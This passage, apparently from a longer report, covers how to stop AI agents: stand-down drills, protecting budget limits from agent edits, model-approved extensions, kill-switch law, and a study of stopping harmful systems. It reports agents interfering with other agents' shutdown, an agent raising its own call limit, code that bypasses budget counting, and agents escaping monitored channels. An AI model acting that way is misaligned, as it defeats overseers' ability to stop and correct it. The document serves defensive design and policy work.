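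The guide's definition of a control incident covers only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. If the Portugal researcher uploads a user's files because of instructions an attacker put on a web page, that isn't primarily a control incident under this definition. The operator would still have to stop the upload and look for leftovers, as in a control incident.

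TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the guide for listing the model, harness, host machine and network as the layers to monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Its writer co-founded the security company Mitiga and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the 2 a.m. job supports this criticism. The job runs on the cloud provider's machine with an access token, so someone monitoring only the agent's own machine and network could easily miss it.

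NIST addressed agent identity separately on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that an agent's access should be temporary and revocable, and that people should be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it. Such tracing would help with agents like those in ExploitGym, which had no common parent among the models but were all launched by OpenAI. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all its principles.

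### Stand-down drills

An organisation can find out whether its stop works by trying it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes running a stand-down drill before giving agents access to an organisation's systems. Testers tell the agents to stop, then check that the agents can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The agents have to be working as a team during the drill, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

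In a rehearsal of the price-plan run, testers could order the stop at record 6,000. They would then look for new requests to the models and for programs still running, try every credential the run had held, and inspect the mail queue and the cloud schedule. They would also check the database for changes missing from the ledger.

Testers can't confirm that a stop reached everything just by watching for activity. If they order the stop at noon and watch for an hour, they won't see a job scheduled for 2 a.m. Gulf News warns that a problem can look finished on a quiet dashboard while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It recommends checking for unfinished transactions and scheduled work before a restart.

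Whether a stop works can also depend on its timing. According to tianpan.co, most existing cancellation tests cancel after the agent has finished, when there is nothing left to cancel. The blog recommends testing stops at four other points, where they can fail in different ways: between steps, in the middle of a tool call, after a tool has acted but before the model receives the result, and while the system is undoing the effects of an earlier stop.

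A drill may pass only because the models did as they were told. To test for a hard stop, the organisation can replace some sub-agents with a simple program that ignores every message and keeps requesting tools. If the run still ends, the stop didn't depend on the sub-agents' cooperation, at least for the kinds of request the program made.

Repeated drills also give a rough estimate of how reliable the stop is. If 30 independent drills all succeed, the organisation can be 95% confident that the stop fails less than about 10% of the time under similar conditions. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 drills, all successful. Neither estimate covers routes the testers didn't know about. The ExploitGym agents communicated through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software, so a drill that checked only the official channels between agents would have missed that route. The organisation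 also needs to repeat the drill whenever it gives the agents a new tool, since the tool may start work that the existing stop doesn't reach.

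## Who can change the limits, and who holds the switch

A drill tests only the limits and permissions in force at the time. If a model can change them later, the hard stop is again only a stop request, because it works only as long as that model leaves them alone. Counters and outside switches were supposed to end the regress by keeping models out of enforcement. Models regain a role in enforcement if the agent can edit the settings that limit it, if a model approves requests for a larger budget, or if models write the runtime.

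### Settings that the agent can edit

A coding agent works in a folder of project files, which may also contain the agent's own settings. Suppose the electric-car agent's settings include a limit of 500 calls. A run reaches the limit and ends with an error, and the user asks the agent to fix it. The agent changes 500 to 5,000, and from then on a model sets the limit. The agent needn't be trying to escape control. A developer might make the same change, and LangChain's page on its step-limit error explains how to raise the limit.

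Part of the solution is to set the limits before the run. If the runtime reads them from a file once at the start and keeps them in memory, a later edit to the file affects only future runs. To protect those runs, the file should also belong to an account that the agent can't use.

The runtime isn't safe if it shares an account with the agent. A program can usually shut down other programs under the same account, and an agent that can run commands and read the user's access key could start a second runtime with a higher limit. It is safer to enforce the limit with a gateway, a small program under another account that holds the only key to the model, counts the calls and refuses any over the limit. Starting more runtimes then doesn't get around the limit, because they all have to call the model through the same gateway.

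In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends something similar. Each agent would have an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, and permissions only for its task. Its calls would pass through a gateway that can inspect them. If the gateway runs on a separate machine, it has some protection even when the agent takes over its own machine. The protection isn't complete, since the agents in OpenAI's July tests broke into other machines too.

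The main drawback is that the agent can't repair its own setup. If the limit is too low, the run ends and a person has to correct the file, perhaps after paying for 500 calls. Someone also has to maintain the second account or machine, which many people won't do for a $25 job.

Only increases need this protection. If an agent lowers its limit from 500 calls to 300, the run is still certain to end, so the runtime can accept the change without asking anyone. The worst result is that useful work stops too early. A hijacked sub-agent could cause this deliberately, so the runtime should let each agent lower only its own share.

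### Requests for more budget

Some good runs need more than their limit, like the comparison that needed 510 calls but had a limit of 500. The system could allow requests for more, but if a language model decides on those requests, it can add to the shared budget, which then no longer guarantees that the run ends.

Suppose a job starts with a limit of 500 calls, each approval adds 200, and the approving model wrongly extends a runaway job with probability *q*. If its answers were independent, it would approve *q*/(1 − *q*) extensions on average before its first refusal. That is one extension and 700 calls in total when *q* is 0.5, nine extensions and 2,300 calls when it is 0.9, and 99 extensions and 20,300 calls when it is 0.99. In practice, the same model would read nearly the same request each time, so if it approves one extension it may approve every one, leaving the run with no limit.

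Letting only a person increase the budget closes this gap if the approval reaches the counter by a route the agent can't write to, such as a separate login. A line in the agent's history saying that the user agreed doesn't prove that they did. The person should also see the runtime's record of how much each agent has used, not only the model's case for continuing.

This makes the run wait, and one that reaches its limit at 11 p.m. may sit idle until morning. The requests also take up people's attention. If 5% of 200 daily runs need an increase and each request takes three minutes to review, that is half an hour of work a day. If the limits are so tight that half the runs need an increase, it is five hours, and the reviewer will probably start approving requests without reading them.

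A reserve avoids much of the waiting. The person approves 800 calls in advance, makes 500 available at once and lets a model release the other 300 if the work seems worth continuing. The model can't add to the total, so the run ends within 800 calls. A mistaken release wastes at most 300 calls, or $15 at 5 cents each. For most research jobs, this looks better than giving a model no ceiling or making a person approve every extension.

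### Models that write the runtime

A coding agent can also work on the runtime. Suppose a company asks one to make the runtime retry failed calls. The agent writes a retry function that calls the model directly and skips the code that deducts from the budget. The existing tests pass because none covers retries. After the next release, retries don't count against the budget, so a call that keeps failing can repeat forever. Unlimited retries were the most common fault that Hou and colleagues found in agent projects.

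The company has to allow only a person to install a new version of the code that enforces the limit. The agent can propose changes by editing a copy. Fixing the limit before the run doesn't help here, because the fault is in the enforcing code. A separate account doesn't help either if the agent's changes go live there automatically.

The person has to be able to read that code, so it should be short. If they can check 300 lines an hour, a 300-line gateway takes an hour, while a 100,000-line runtime would take 333 hours and nobody would read it properly. If the gateway does the counting, models can rewrite the rest of the runtime fairly freely. The faulty retry function would still have to go through the gateway, which would count every attempt against the limit.

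A model can help review a change by looking for faults or writing tests. But if its approval is enough to install the change, the model also needs a reviewer. Requiring human review slows urgent fixes, and the person may miss a fault that a model would have caught, so it makes sense to use both a person and a model.

### Stopping one agent through another

Even with all these separations, a person's order to stop may still have to pass through a model. In a September 2026 study of 17 models, reported by Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The settings were artificial, and the study doesn't show that models would interfere this way in ordinary use or could defeat a well-designed switch.

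But a top model that has to stop its own sub-agents is shutting down other agents, so people shouldn't rely on its cooperation. Agrawal and colleagues also showed theoretically that agents that defer individually may not defer together. The top model can still cancel the Portugal researcher when the tax rate has turned up elsewhere, but a person's order to end the run should go straight to the runtime, which should cancel every loop itself. The person can then check the runtime's list of open loops instead of asking the top model whether the sub-agents have stopped.

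### Who guards the guardians

If only people can raise the limit, install the gateway and order the stop, the whole arrangement depends on those people. They can be careless, or under pressure to finish a project. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves, in a satire about a husband who has his wife watched. The economist Leonid Hurwicz borrowed the question for his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*

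Hurwicz was a founder of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. In the theory, players can make only the moves the rules allow, but real people can also cheat, so someone has to enforce the rules. The enforcers have interests of their own, and appointing guardians to watch them seems to require an endless chain of guardians.

Hurwicz thought the chain of guardians could end. Guardians can check one another, and some people will enforce a rule against their own interest because they are committed to it. If such people can notice violations and act on them, less committed guardians also have a reason to behave.

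Suppose increasing a risky job's budget requires three signatures, and 30% of the staff would refuse an improper request whatever the pressure. If the signatories are chosen at random, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With five signatories, it is 83%. If the manager who wants the increase picks them, the chance may be close to zero, so the right to choose the signatories needs protecting too.

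This solution suits models less well. Hurwicz was concerned with guardians who break the rules for their own gain, and commitment is a remedy for that. But a model can be fully committed to a budget rule and still approve 200 more calls because it has misjudged the job. Mutual checking also works best when the guardians make different mistakes, and language models tend to make the same ones. No one can yet verify that a model is committed, which is much the same problem as verifying that it is corrigible.

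It makes sense to require several signatures to continue past a limit, but any one of the signatories should be able to stop a run. If stopping also took several signatures, one person's mistake or absence could keep a dangerous run going. An escalator's red button works this way, since anyone nearby can press it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out two ways this can fail. A needless press can injure riders, and sometimes nobody presses the button at all. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. A company that lets all its staff stop an agent should therefore also assign someone to watch it.

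### Who holds which switch

Control of an agent is usually divided for commercial reasons. The model's provider can withhold output, the business using the agent can cut off its tools, and a cloud company may run the server. When an agent is part of business software, it isn't clear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should shut it down, according to IT Brew. Each may assume the other will do it, and neither can stop everything alone.

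The holders of the switch can also disagree. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A way around the models' safeguards had prompted the order, and Anthropic objected that this problem was narrow and already known. The public version was available again worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

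Throughout this dispute, the company was able to cut off access. The two sides disagreed about who had the right to order the cutoff and on what evidence. Perez notes that the order was an export-control measure, because the United States had no law designed for stopping an AI system.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often people or built-in controls stop AI systems that cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop rules for classifying them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

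For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Their answers matched on what stopped the system in 80% of the incidents Perez kept, and on feasibility in 60%. Perez settled the disagreements with rules fixed before that stage began, and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm.

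The method is a small example of guardians checking one another. The disagreements showed Perez where to look, but they couldn't reveal mistakes both models made. When Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, 5 needed changing.

There were 1,213 incidents after excluding those in which AI was incidental. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Financial Express describes all 972 as having no usable stop, which isn't quite right.

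Built-in switches accounted for only 32 of the 241 times a system was stopped. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

The pattern differs for agents, as the next table shows. The last two columns count only cases where a stop was possible but absent.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
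|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agent acting over several steps | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Agents were stopped more often than other systems, but where a stop was missing, the gap was technical six times as often as legal. The headline finding that law is the main obstacle therefore doesn't apply to agents. Even the figures for agents have little to do with call trees, because only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. The data also end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

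The legal share for other systems also calls for caution. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by a fixed rule, and there is no figure for how well the two models agreed on the legal and technical labels. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm would seldom appear in it.

### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. Most of these requirements concern a service or a use of it. Only laws in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system in operation.

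Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that they should have built-in constraints they can't override, the same principle as preventing an agent from changing its own limits. The business using the system assigns the person who oversees it, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

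These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An agent that compares car taxes probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

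#### The US bill

The main U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to a subcommittee. It had not become law when Perez reviewed it in October. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an emergency button.

The House bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. These include a system changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, so an agent raising its own limit might count.

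The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would have to verify this. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so a very large company might be able to afford to delay complying.

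The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so it isn't clear that the bill would have applied to it.

#### California's order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that could lead to a kill switch for the most advanced models, though it doesn't require one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

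The panel had to consider a proposal for an independent organisation to keep checking that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Repeated checks matter because a developer, or a model writing the developer's code, can break a switch that passed its first test.

The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The state would also gain power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California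 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

This comes fairly close to Hurwicz's guardians who check one another. Auditors would test the developers, the state would license the auditors, and courts could review the state's orders. The auditors are a weak point if the developers choose and pay them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR saying auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel recommends that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself and be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that isn't independent enough.

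On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature returns on 7 December. Until it passes such a law, the state can't order these shutdowns.
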